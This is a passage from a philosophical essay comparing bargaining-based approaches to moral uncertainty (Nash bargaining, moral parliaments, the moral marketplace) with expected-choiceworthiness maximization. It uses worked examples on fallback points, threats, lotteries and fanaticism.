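If we multiply all the utilitarians' numbers by a million, every option's score rises by the same factor, 1,000,000^0.1, or about 4, so the agent does what she did before. A utilitarian who thinks both issues are a million times more important than the egoists do can't use that in the negotiation.

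This also means that two theories in which the agent has equal credence have equal influence, even if far more is at stake according to one than the other. Greaves notes the extreme case of a theory on which all the available options are equally good. Its delegate can't gain from any deal, so if the disagreement point is set at that common level, the theory's factor is always 0 and every option scores 0. Even a tiny credence in such a theory leaves the agent with almost no guidance. We could exclude theories that rank all the options equally, but a theory on which one option is better than another by a billionth of a point would still count in full.

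### Is this MEC in disguise?

MEC can also avoid comparing theories directly if we rescale each theory's numbers by their spread. In the three-option case, both theories' numbers already run from 0 to 1, so equalizing their ranges changes nothing. Equalizing their variances doesn't change the choice either, because the two sets of numbers are mirror images. Both versions of MEC pick the compromise for credences between 0.3 and 0.7, as the Nash solution does, so bargaining may seem to be just MEC with a particular way of rescaling.

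*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about combining moral theories, points out that if an outcome can't be improved by one theory's standards without making it worse by another's, it maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' utilities. The post classes the Nash solution as a "collective normalisation", meaning that the weight given to one theory depends on the other theories and on the agent's credences.

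From the logarithms, we can work out that each theory's weight is the agent's credence in it divided by its gain. When her credences are 90% and 10%, the gains are 0.9 and 0.233, so the weights are 1 and 0.43, a ratio of 7 to 3. The less likely theory counts as much as it would under MEC if she had 30% credence in it. But with those weights, the likelier theory's favourite option and the compromise have the same total, so an agent who followed MEC could pick either and would have no reason to hold a lottery.

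The two methods also share a weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards charitable grants and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans do. He has four applications.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
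| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research is worse than the cash transfers on both theories, so it shouldn't affect Abdullah's choice among the others. Suppose he has 50% credence in each theory. Without the migraine research, each theory's numbers span 10 points, and the disease project wins under MEC with an average of 12, against 10 for the transfers. Including the migraine research widens the first theory's range to 70 points. If he equalizes the ranges by dividing that theory's numbers by seven, the transfers win by about 5.7 to 5.6.

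Bargaining has the same problem if the disagreement point is each theory's worst available outcome. Without the migraine research, the disease project offers gains of 5 and 9 and the transfers offer 0 and 10, so the disease project wins. Adding the migraine research changes the gains to 65 and 9 for the disease project and 60 and 10 for the transfers. The transfers then win, because their gains multiply to 600 and the disease project's to 585. When setting the range or the disagreement point, both methods can solve the problem by ignoring any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge the two methods roughly equal on this test.

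### Preferring the coin toss

The methods differ most clearly over lotteries. If an agent splits her credence evenly between two theories and can choose only from their two favourite options, each favourite scores 0 and a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5. The Nash solution is the toss, even though its result must be one of the two options that scored 0.

This violates Independence, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, if L is at least as good as M, then a chance of L, with N otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of M, with N otherwise. So if A and B are equally good, a coin toss between them is as good as a toss between A and A, which is just A. Every version of MEC satisfies the axiom, so the Nash solution can't be MEC under any rescaling.

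The violation causes a practical difficulty. If the coin comes up A and the agent consults the formula again before she acts, both options are still open to her, so she gets the same answer and has to toss again. To act, she needs to commit to the result of the first toss.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Peitler argues that a public coin toss seems fair partly for reasons the theory should set aside. The loser may feel better for having had a chance, the toss may stop a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, and a coin is an obvious way to break a tie. To exclude these reasons, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret.

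A lottery among moral theories is already much like the secret toss, because theories can't feel slighted. If we still favour the toss, it must be because we think a theory with 50% credence, or 10%, should have a real chance of determining what the agent does. Someone attracted to the parliament as a way to protect minority theories may well think so, but that is a reason to reject Independence and shouldn't be presented as neutral mathematics.

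Peitler proposes a different solution, which adds up the players' gains after rescaling them so that each player's disagreement point is 0 and best option is 1. A version with unequal weights makes the same choices as MEC in the three-option case when the weights are credences. Like Nash's solution, Peitler's does not depend on the choice of units, avoids waste and treats players alike when their situations are alike. Under Peitler's solution, the group never does better by randomizing than by taking the best sure option. However, Peitler has to weaken Nash's condition on smaller sets, because the full version conflicts with the other requirements.

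In the three-option case, with 75% credence in the likelier theory, Peitler's weighted solution picks that theory's favourite over the compromise, by 0.75 to 0.70. If we delete the less likely theory's favourite, which the agent wasn't going to choose anyway, the compromise becomes the best option left for that theory, so its score under that theory rises from 0.7 to 1. The compromise then wins overall by 0.775 to 0.75. The Nash solution doesn't change if the disagreement point stays the same. So the agent must either let options she would never choose affect her decision or accept that a coin toss can be better than both of its outcomes.

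### Several decisions in a row

*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper 2023) extends the objection using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If an agent satisfies the expected utility axioms and never goes against a preference that all her theories share, she must be maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness, with the same weights in every decision. Hänni and Popper show that the Nash solution changes the weights from one decision to the next.

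In one example, an agent has equal credence in two theories and faces two decisions, each with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two theories in the first decision, and (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the second. The Nash solution to both decisions is a fair coin toss. The toss maximizes the unweighted sum of the two theories' values in the first decision, but in the second it maximizes the sum only if the second theory's values count double.

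If values add up across the two decisions, the tosses are worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 to the first theory and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the second. The agent could instead have followed the second theory in the first decision and the first theory in the second. That would have been worth 2 to the first theory and still 1 to the second, so the two bargains are wasteful together even though each looks efficient alone. She could avoid the waste by having the delegates bargain over both decisions at once, but then what she should do depends on which decisions she groups together.

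MEC has a similar problem if the agent rescales the theories separately for each decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, who argue for equalizing variances in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), prove that any method that rescales this way can lead her to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as voting on two options at a time can. They prefer to set the scale once, using all the decisions she might face and how likely she is to face them. With the weights fixed, she satisfies Hänni and Popper's condition. Working out the scale would require her to know a great deal about possible decisions, but so would a bargain that covered all her decisions.

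### An unsettled comparison

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation of Independence as an objection in itself. Any method that truly differs from MEC must violate at least one axiom of expected utility theory, so treating each violation as disqualifying would rule out every such method in advance.

They are more worried about how the Nash solution handles risk. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and thinks some fact is as likely to be true as false. Act a is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second if the fact is true, and the reverse if it is false. Act b is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second either way. Under MEC the acts are equally good, with an average of 1.5. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the Nash solution ranks a higher, at 1.5 against about 1.41 for b, because a has the same expected value on both theories.

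This caution covers only doubt about which moral theory is true, because the formula averages over the possible facts before it takes logarithms. An act that will turn out either wonderful or terrible according to every theory can therefore score as well as one that is safe according to every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that people who like moral compromises want the safe act, and that the Nash solution therefore gives them the wrong kind of caution.

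In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. They objected to its treatment of risk and to the way its verdict depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. They thought the best case for bargaining was that it is somewhat less prone to fanaticism, though not immune, and they weren't sure that fanaticism is a fault. The abstract of the 2023 working paper still favoured MEC, but when the paper appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they considered it an open question whether bargaining or MEC with rescaled theories is better.

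## What does each theory fall back on if no deal is struck?

The Nash formula measures gains from the disagreement point, so the choice of that point largely determines how much a small theory gets. A delegate won't accept a deal that is worse for her theory than no deal, and if her theory would do nearly as well without one, she can hold out for better terms.

Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories whose delegates must divide £100 between two charities. Each delegate cares about only one of the charities and values every pound equally. If neither charity would get anything without a deal, the formula gives each of them £50. If one charity would get £40 even without a deal, the delegates have only the other £60 to bargain over. The formula splits that evenly, so that charity ends up with £70 and the other with £30.

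In a pay dispute, the fallback, or disagreement point, is what would happen without a deal, such as a strike that costs both sides money. Delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so no real event determines their fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever fallback makes the model produce satisfactory answers. Lloyd objects in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that the fallback should follow from the idea behind the model. Lloyd's position seems safer, because someone who picks the fallback by looking at the answers must already know how much a minority theory deserves, which is what she wanted to learn from the model.

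### Worst outcomes, lotteries and doing nothing

Each theory could fall back on its worst available outcome, but a terrible option that nobody wants can then change the decision, as Abdullah's grant applications showed. Another possible fallback is a lottery that gives each theory's top-ranked option a chance equal to the agent's credence in that theory. This lottery isn't well defined if a theory ranks several options joint first, because which of them wins may matter a great deal under the other theories.

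Both fallbacks penalize risk-averse theories. Lloyd describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose that, on the global-health theory, the value of a share of the money is its square root, so a certain 36% is as good as a 60% chance of everything. The other theory is risk-neutral. With the lottery as the fallback, the global-health delegate prefers any certain share above 36% to the gamble, and the formula gives her charities only about half of the money. With worst outcomes as the fallback, they get about 43%. The theory the banker finds more probable ends up with the smaller share because its delegate is risk-averse. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should matter here.

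A third possible fallback is whatever happens if the agent does nothing. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. The agent has 90% credence in a theory that forbids the push and 10% in one that requires it. If doing nothing is the fallback, the delegate for the theory that forbids the push already has what she wants and can refuse any deal that gives George even a small chance of dying. She could still refuse if the agent had only 1% credence in her theory, so this fallback gives a veto to any theory that inaction satisfies.

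The fallback can also leave a likely theory with almost no bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when the formula will follow a theory with 1% credence against one with 99%. Suppose there are two options, and each theory values its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Having no deal is worth 0 on the unlikely theory but −1,000 on the likely one. The likely theory's delegate therefore gains 1,000 even if she gives in completely, and only 1,001 if she gets her way. Because the formula responds to proportional gains, it picks the unlikely theory's favourite outright. With the other values unchanged, it does so whenever the likely theory's loss from having no deal is greater than 99.

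### A change of default that reverses the result

The status quo may not be as neutral a default as it seems. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) argues that giving everyone a say in the long-term future would hedge against a wrong moral theory ending up in control. A commenter on the essay, who had worked on a moral parliament tool at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, warned that the results of Nash bargaining depend heavily on the default.

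The commenter's example has two worldviews, which the formula weights equally. In one, suffering matters wherever it occurs, in proportion to its amount. In the other, only what happens locally matters. The choice is between options A and B.

| | Gain for the worldview that cares about everyone | Gain for the local worldview | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, measured from the status quo | 2 | 10 | 20 |
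| Option B, measured from the status quo | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Option A, measured from the worst outcome | 10,002 | 12 | 120,024 |
| Option B, measured from the worst outcome | 10,004 | 8 | 80,032 |

B wins if gains are measured from the status quo, but A wins if they are measured from the worst possible outcome, even though each option leads to exactly the same results in both cases. The worldview that cares about everyone prefers B by 2 points either way. Those 2 points double its gain from the status quo. But this worldview has so much to lose in the worst outcome that it gains 10,000 points just by avoiding that outcome, and 2 points are too small a share of that gain to win the decision for B.

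The status quo isn't neutral either. As the commenter points out, anyone happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power, so a default of "more of the same" favours people who like things as they are. A default of no future would make it hard to bargain with anti-natalists.

### Giving each theory its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory replaces the parliament with a market. Each theory's delegate owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. The delegate can spend her share as she likes or make contracts with the other delegates. If they make no contract, each spends her share as her own theory recommends, and the result is the disagreement point.

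Two of the three authors had already developed versions of the idea separately. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, divides a person's money and time among "sub-agents" and relies on everyday intuitions about bargaining to say what they would do. Lloyd's version is more formal and starts from an analogy with property. No society has enough resources to satisfy everyone, and one way to cope is to give people property and let them trade. Rights over conduct can work similarly. For example, someone who knows a neighbour's embarrassing secret is free to tell it, but he can also sell his silence by signing a nondisclosure agreement. Lloyd credits Holden Karnofsky's 2016 and 2018 blog posts with some of the same ideas.

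The simplest case is Kaczmarek and colleagues' Torn Up. Jane is giving away her fortune. One theory favours funding deworming pills for children abroad, and the other favours soup kitchens near her home. Neither charity helps or hinders the other, and each theory's delegate thinks her own charity is best, so the delegates have nothing to trade. If Jane has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, she gives 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

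MEC would rarely recommend such a split. Suppose that, on a common scale, each theory values a dollar for its own charity at five times a dollar for the other's. Moving one percentage point of the fortune from soup kitchens to deworming adds 4 points on the theory that favors deworming and subtracts 4 on the other. The expected gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 for each percentage point moved, so under MEC Jane should give the whole fortune to deworming.

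Kaczmarek and colleagues think that splitting the money is common sense, and they note that some large donors already do something like it. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that handled Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving, called its version "worldview diversification". But Torn Up is weaker evidence for the marketplace than it looks, because the delegates end with a proportional split only by starting with one, and the theory offers no independent argument that 60% confidence should become 60% of a budget.

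Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that when the value of each charity rises linearly with spending, the Nash solution with worst outcomes as the fallback also recommends a proportional split. But it rates tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole sum to the winner as equally good. They suspect that most people who want to split a donation wouldn't be equally content with the coin toss. Under the marketplace, the agent at least has a reason to start with the split, since each delegate already owns her share and gains nothing by staking it.

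A fixed share also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a man who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car. He is fairly sure that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would be admirable but optional, but he has some sympathy for Peter Singer's view that keeping it would be seriously wrong. Because giving is permissible on both views and keeping the money may be gravely wrong, MEC favors giving all of it, however small his sympathy for Singer's view.

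In the marketplace, Singer's delegate can appeal to the common-sense delegate but has nothing to offer her. She doesn't mind either way, so Kaczmarek and colleagues hold that the man may give everything or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view. If that is 10%, the minority theory is guaranteed a tenth of the money but has no claim on the rest, which he can put towards the car.

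### When the delegates make a contract

The marketplace departs from the proportional split when every delegate can do better. One example is the choice that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation, in which Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Let f, c and m be the shares of her savings that go to the fertility programme, contraception and malaria nets. The choiceworthiness of her gifts is then:

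Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a contract, f and c are both 0.5 and both totals are 0. The credences have already determined how much each delegate owns, and Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula, without credences as exponents. The product of the two gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)². Any imbalance between fertility and contraception lowers the product, and more money for nets raises it. Jane should therefore give everything to malaria nets, which is worth 3 on each theory.

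Now suppose her credences are unequal, with 80% in total utilitarianism. Without a contract, she gives 80% to fertility and 20% to contraception, which is worth 6 to total utilitarianism and −6 to anti-natalism. The total utilitarian delegate now refuses to put everything into nets, because that would be worth only 3 to total utilitarianism. But funding both fertility and contraception still wastes money, so the delegates agree to drop contraception and put 56% into fertility and 44% into nets.

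The table compares this deal with what Jane would do under other fallbacks. The first three rows use credences as exponents, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do.

| Fallback | Fertility | Nets | Worth to total utilitarianism (80%) | Worth to anti-natalism (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10% | 90% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Each theory's worst outcome | 43% | 57% | 6.0 | −2.6 |
| Credence-weighted lottery | 64% | 36% | 7.5 | −5.3 |
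| Each theory's own share of the money | 56% | 44% | 6.9 | −4.3 |

The minority theory does far better if the fallback is doing nothing than if each theory has its own share of the money to spend. If nothing happens without a deal, the total utilitarian delegate needs the anti-natalist's consent to spend anything. With her own share, she can spend without that consent and outspend the anti-natalist four to one.

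Plant expects bargaining to fail when the shares are very unequal. If one delegate has £1,000 to save lives and another has £1 to reduce the population, the richer delegate may prefer letting the other undo a pound's worth of her work to accepting a compromise. That is true if the compromise would commit her whole budget. But if money is divisible and its effects add up as they do in Procreation, each delegate can move just £1 to a cause that both support. The richer delegate loses nothing, because her pound was only cancelling her rival's, and the £2 now does some good on both views.

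Lloyd uses a different bargaining rule because the Nash formula works only for theories that rank gambles by their expected value, and some moral theories give extra weight to the worst that could happen. Under Lloyd's rule, each delegate ranks the deals that beat the fallback and can't be improved for one delegate without making another worse off. The group then picks the deal whose lowest position in any delegate's ranking is highest. Suppose three delegates rank three deals X–Y–Z, Z–Y–X and Y–X–Z. They choose Y because it is the only deal that no one ranks last. The rule needs only rankings, and Lloyd presents it as one promising option.

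Delegates can also trade different kinds of resources. In Lloyd's example, Kathleen must decide how to use both her working life and her money. According to one theory, the world needs more climate researchers, and according to the other, it needs more donations to global health. The climate delegate can give its share of her money to the global health delegate in return for some of that delegate's share of her working hours. Kathleen then divides her career between research and a well-paid software job, and gives all her spare money to global health. If she starts out in debt, each delegate inherits a proportional share of the debt and has to pay it off first.

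But if nobody can do useful climate research part-time, the climate delegate must buy all of Kathleen's working hours, and may not be able to. If the delegate can't, Kathleen becomes a full-time software developer and the two delegates divide her donations. A small theory's delegate may therefore never be able to buy something indivisible, such as a career, though it can always buy a little of anything that comes in small amounts.

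### Choices that can't be divided

In Mining Safari, another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, ten giraffes are stuck in shaft A of a flooding mine and twenty canaries in shaft B. The agent has time to block only one shaft fully, which saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. If she divides her bricks between the shafts, the debris kills all the animals. If she blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. She gives equal credence to Singer's utilitarianism, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, on which it counts a quarter as much in this example.

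| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each delegate owned half the bricks and used them on her favourite shaft, they would produce the outcome both think worst. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore hold a lottery for the right to decide, instead of dividing the bricks. Each delegate's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in her theory, and the delegates can agree before the draw on what the winner will do.

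Without an agreement, Singer's delegate would block shaft B and Kagan's would block shaft A. The even lottery is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on Kagan's. If they promise to block neither shaft whoever wins, they get 16 and 8, so they make the promise. (Six giraffes and twelve canaries actually come to 18 and 9 on the stated assumptions, not 16 and 8, but the delegates would make the same deal.)

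With the table's numbers, both delegates accept this promise only if the agent's credence in Singer's view is between 40% and 60%. Outside that range, one of them would prefer the lottery to a promise to block neither shaft.

In the trolley case, the delegates have nothing to trade unless the agent is deciding something else at the same time. One wants the highest possible chance that the agent pushes George, and the other wants the lowest. So they make no contract, and the agent pushes George with 10% probability. Newberry and Ord object to this kind of randomizing, and Kaczmarek and colleagues take the objection seriously. It seems odd that a random draw could settle whether killing George is permissible, and odder still that the agent should kill him when she is 90% sure that doing so is terribly wrong. One of the three authors finds the lottery plausible, while another finds it "wildly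 unattractive".

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore offer a second way to handle indivisible choices. The delegates still bargain as if the lottery were real, but the agent then does whatever their contracts make most probable. If several options tie, she may pick any of them. Under this rule, she doesn't push George. They argue that the adjustment isn't arbitrary, because a theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty should give people a definite plan, which a lottery doesn't do.

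This is close to the hidden count in Bostrom's parliament, and it has the same drawback. The delegate with a 10% chance of deciding George's fate now has no chance. Larger parties can lose out too. If the agent had 70% credence in Singer's view in Mining Safari, the lottery would be worth 17 to Singer's delegate and 6.5 to Kagan's. Under the Nash solution, the agent would block neither shaft with 62.5% probability and otherwise block shaft B, which is worth 17.5 to Singer's delegate and about 6.9 to Kagan's. If she rounds this to the likelier option, she blocks neither shaft, which is worth 16 to Singer's delegate, less than the 17 it could have had by refusing to bargain.

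Lloyd keeps the lottery but holds a separate draw for each indivisible unit of a resource. Suppose a donor has ten equal grants to make, and a theory with 10% credence has no deal with the others. In a single draw for all ten grants, the theory has a 90% chance of getting nothing. That chance falls to about 35% with ten separate draws, and to about 0.003% if the money is split into a hundred smaller grants, each with its own draw. The more finely the agent can divide her resources, the closer the draws come to a proportional split, but an agent who faces one grave choice still has only one draw.

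Plant describes someone choosing between salad and factory-farmed meat, with 40% credence that eating the meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is fine. Dividing the plate 40 to 60 doesn't work, because even a smaller portion of meat would be seriously wrong on the first view. Plant also rejects a lottery in this case, because it ignores the stakes. The 60% party could also overpower the 40% party and order the meat, and bargaining between two theories would then give the same answer as the favourite-theory rule. Plant thinks this would be rare, because the smaller party also owns a share of the person's future time and money, and the larger one may want its cooperation later.

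That answer works only if the smaller party keeps its property after losing a vote. If the larger party can ignore the smaller party's wishes about dinner, there has to be a reason it can't also seize the smaller party's budget. In the marketplace, the reason is that each delegate owns her share of the money from the beginning, but nobody owns 40% of a single decision in the same way.

### How often do delegates find a deal?

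Kaczmarek and colleagues built their cases to show when a contract is possible. The commenter on John's essay had seen attempts to divide a budget among many worldviews at once. The team began with the marketplace's fallback, in which each worldview spends its own share of the budget as it wishes. They found that real bargains were rare. Each worldview often had an option that suited it especially well, so all of them preferred the default to any change.

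When the team set the fallback at a neutral zero instead of each worldview's own slice, the formula did produce compromises, but many of the worldviews would have done better by keeping their slices.

These results suggest that Torn Up may be a more typical case than Procreation. Procreation needs two theories whose favourite projects undo each other and a third project that both value. Charities for global health, animals and future generations mostly don't cancel each other out, and a specialist in any of these areas will usually find an option in that area that she thinks is several times better than the best compromise. If so, most of what a minority theory gets from the marketplace comes from the initial division of the budget, and bargaining adds little.

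### Threats

When gains are measured from a fallback, a delegate can improve her own position by making her rival's fallback worse. Suppose in Torn Up, with 60% credence behind deworming, the soup-kitchen delegate threatens to spend her 40% on lobbying against deworming programmes, and every dollar of lobbying undoes two dollars' worth of deworming. If the talks failed, deworming would end up with 60 − 80 = −20 and soup kitchens with 0. With that fallback, the Nash formula gives soup kitchens 60% of the fortune instead of 40%. The delegate never has to carry out her threat, and she doesn't want to, because it would leave the soup kitchens with nothing.

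The marketplace rules this out by definition. At its disagreement point, each delegate spends her share as her theory recommends, and the soup-kitchen theory doesn't recommend lobbying against deworming.

Bargaining theory offers a more general approach. *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, connects Nash's solution with two other ways of dividing gains. One is the CoCo value, which applies when the parties can pay each other. They do whatever produces the most money in total, then evenly split the surplus over their fallbacks. Diffractor points out in a later post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, that this rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. If Ann finds a way to cause Ben $1,000 of harm at no cost to herself, the fallback becomes $0 for Ann and −$1,000 for Ben. Agreeing that she won't do it saves $1,000,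 which they split evenly, so Ben pays Ann $500.

To avoid this, Diffractor drops the seemingly harmless assumption that having more options never leaves a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Giving her a steering wheel leaves her worse off, because her opponent can then demand that she swerve sometimes. People may reasonably give way to someone who can't do otherwise, but it doesn't follow that they should give way to someone who chose to make a threat.

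Diffractor proposes that the fallback should be the actions each side would take if the talks failed. More precisely, it should be an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better for itself by changing only its own action. If hurting Ben would cost Ann even a dollar, she wouldn't do it once the talks were over, so the fallback doesn't include her threat and Ben pays nothing. It leaves out the soup-kitchen delegate's threat for the same reason. The marketplace's fallback is an equilibrium in both Torn Up and Procreation, because each delegate does best by funding her favourite charity whatever the other does.

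Diffractor prefers a version in which the two sides can coordinate their fallback actions using a shared random signal, partly because such equilibria are easier to compute. But Diffractor admits that there are usually many equilibria, some of which favour one side, and no principled way to choose among them. Diffractor also admits that with three or more parties, it is unclear what any group could get on its own, because that depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights. A moral parliament with a dozen theories would have both problems.

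One objection in the comments is that the proposal assumes people decide what to do only after talks fail. A party that can choose its policy in advance may do better by committing to a threat that would hurt it to carry out, just as a driver in a game of chicken might do well to remove her own steering wheel. The comments also include a suggestion to base the fallback on what happens when real negotiations break down. Neither point helps much with imaginary delegates, because their designer can stipulate that they never commit to threats, and they have no record of failed talks to study.

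Even if threats are banned, a delegate keeps any leverage she has from sincere opposition. If anti-natalists favoured some harmless charity of their own, Jane's total utilitarian delegate would put her half of the savings into fertility, get a result worth 5 and have no reason to compromise. But the anti-natalist delegate sincerely wants to spend her half on contraception, which lowers the total utilitarian's fallback from 5 to 0. The total utilitarian therefore settles for malaria nets, which are worth 3 to her.

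## Can a theory with enormous stakes take over?

Under MEC, a theory with enormous stakes can take over. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who thinks that species makes no moral difference in itself but is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, more than a billion for every human. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put the ratio at 11 to 12 orders of magnitude, but with about 8 billion people it is nine.) If she gives one chance in a million to a view on which an insect's suffering counts as much as a person's, the expected number of insects that matter is 10¹³, over a thousand times the human population. Unless insects are far harder to help than people, MEC requires her to devote nearly all her time, money and energy to them, although she is almost certain that this achieves nothing.

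Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a starker case, Lives or Souls. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation will save one child's life. The same donation to the imaginary Against Hell Foundation will save someone from eternal damnation, if a certain religion is true. If the donor gives that religion a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and it holds that a soul is worth a billion lives, the second donation has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so MEC recommends it. Lowering her credence to one in a trillion reverses the recommendation, but only until someone describes a religion on which a soul is worth enough more.

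### Why higher stakes buy nothing in the bargain

Multiplying all of a theory's values by a positive constant leaves the Nash solution unchanged, as the bargain between Bostrom's utilitarians and egoists showed. A delegate who insists that everything is a million times more important than the others think would also lose a million times more if the talks failed, so her bargaining position stays the same.

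In Lives or Souls, if the fallback is each theory's worst outcome, the donor has a one-in-a-million chance of funding the Against Hell Foundation, whether a soul is worth a billion lives or 10¹⁰⁰. Under the moral marketplace, she gives it a millionth of her money.

This protection comes from Nash's formula, and Kaczmarek and colleagues note that some other bargaining rules lack it, including one by the economist Ehud Kalai. In its simplest form, Kalai's rule gives all parties equal gains. If two theories favour different options and have equal stakes, each option gets a 50% chance. If one theory's stakes then grow tenfold, a 1-in-11 chance is enough to give its delegate the same gain as her rival, so higher stakes reduce her influence.

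Because a Nash bargain doesn't depend on the scale of a theory's values, it also avoids a problem about how to divide credence. MacAskill and colleagues hold that multiplying all of a theory's values by a constant gives a distinct theory, which recommends the same acts but assigns them more importance. Suppose an agent gives half of her credence in utilitarianism to the ordinary version, a quarter to one with ten times the stakes, an eighth to one with a hundred times the stakes, and so on. The expected stakes are 0.5 + 2.5 + 12.5 + …, which grows without limit. MEC can avoid this only if her credence falls faster than the stakes rise, and it is hard to see what evidence she could use to decide how fast it should fall. In a Nash bargain, all these versions rank the options identically, so they count as one theory and she needn't divide her credence among them.

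### How a 1% theory can still win

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining resists fanaticism because every party has to find the outcome acceptable. But an outcome counts as acceptable to a party if it is no worse than having no deal, so a party whose theory rates having no deal as terrible will accept almost anything.

Suppose theory 1 favours option a₁ and theory 2 favours a₂, and the agent chooses a₂ with probability q. The gains are:

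Theory 1: u₁(a₁) − d₁ − q × [u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)]

Theory 2: u₂(a₁) − d₂ + q × [u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁)]

Raising q slightly changes the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of these gains at the rate

p₂ × [u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁)] / (theory 2's gain) − p₁ × [u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)] / (theory 1's gain)

This rate falls as q rises. If it is still positive when q reaches 1, the agent should choose a₂ outright. At that point the gains are u₁(a₂) − d₁ and u₂(a₂) − d₂, and rearranging gives Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition:

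p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first bracket is what theory 1 loses by conceding, divided by what it still gains over no deal. The second bracket is 1 if theory 2 ranks a₁ and no deal equally, and more than 1 if it ranks no deal lower.

In the earlier case, a theory has 1% credence and its rival would lose 1,000 times more from having no deal than from giving in. The left side is 1/99, or about 0.0101. The first bracket is 0.001 and the second is 1, so a₂ wins by a wide margin. With smaller losses the agent randomizes, as the table shows for a second bracket of 1.

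| How much worse no deal is than conceding, for the 99% theory (as a multiple of the cost of conceding) | Probability that the agent follows the 1% theory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

Theory 2's stakes don't matter here, because multiplying its values by a constant leaves the second bracket unchanged. Its delegate wins because failing to reach a deal would be disastrous for her opponent. If it were just as disastrous for her, with a loss 1,000 times what she stands to gain from a₂ over a₁, the second bracket would be 1,001. The right side would then be about 1, and the agent would choose a₁ outright.

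There is also a ceiling on what a small theory can take. Let sᵢ be theory i's gain under the Nash solution and xᵢ its gain under any other available deal that leaves no theory below its fallback. A small step towards the other deal can't raise the sum of the logarithms, which implies that

p₁x₁/s₁ + p₂x₂/s₂ + … + pₙxₙ/sₙ ≤ 1

No term is negative, so each is at most 1, and sᵢ is at least pᵢxᵢ. Each theory therefore gains at least its credence times the largest gain it could have had. In the case above, the 99% theory could gain at most 1,001, so its guaranteed gain is about 991, and its actual gain is 1,000.

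MEC has no such ceiling, but how much protection the ceiling gives depends on the fallback. Suppose that without a deal, Heiyau stops working and caring for her children. According to common-sense morality, giving up all her savings and holidays may be less than 1% as bad as that. The bargain could then require her to give up all of them for a theory about insects in which she has 1% credence.

With only two options, a less likely theory with enormous stakes can't take over if the fallback is each theory's worst outcome or the credence-weighted lottery, because the likelier theory would be no better off conceding completely than having no deal. A takeover requires a fallback from outside the two options, such as doing nothing, or a third option that is much worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it unclear whether the cases that worry people about fanaticism meet the condition.

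### Doubts about facts

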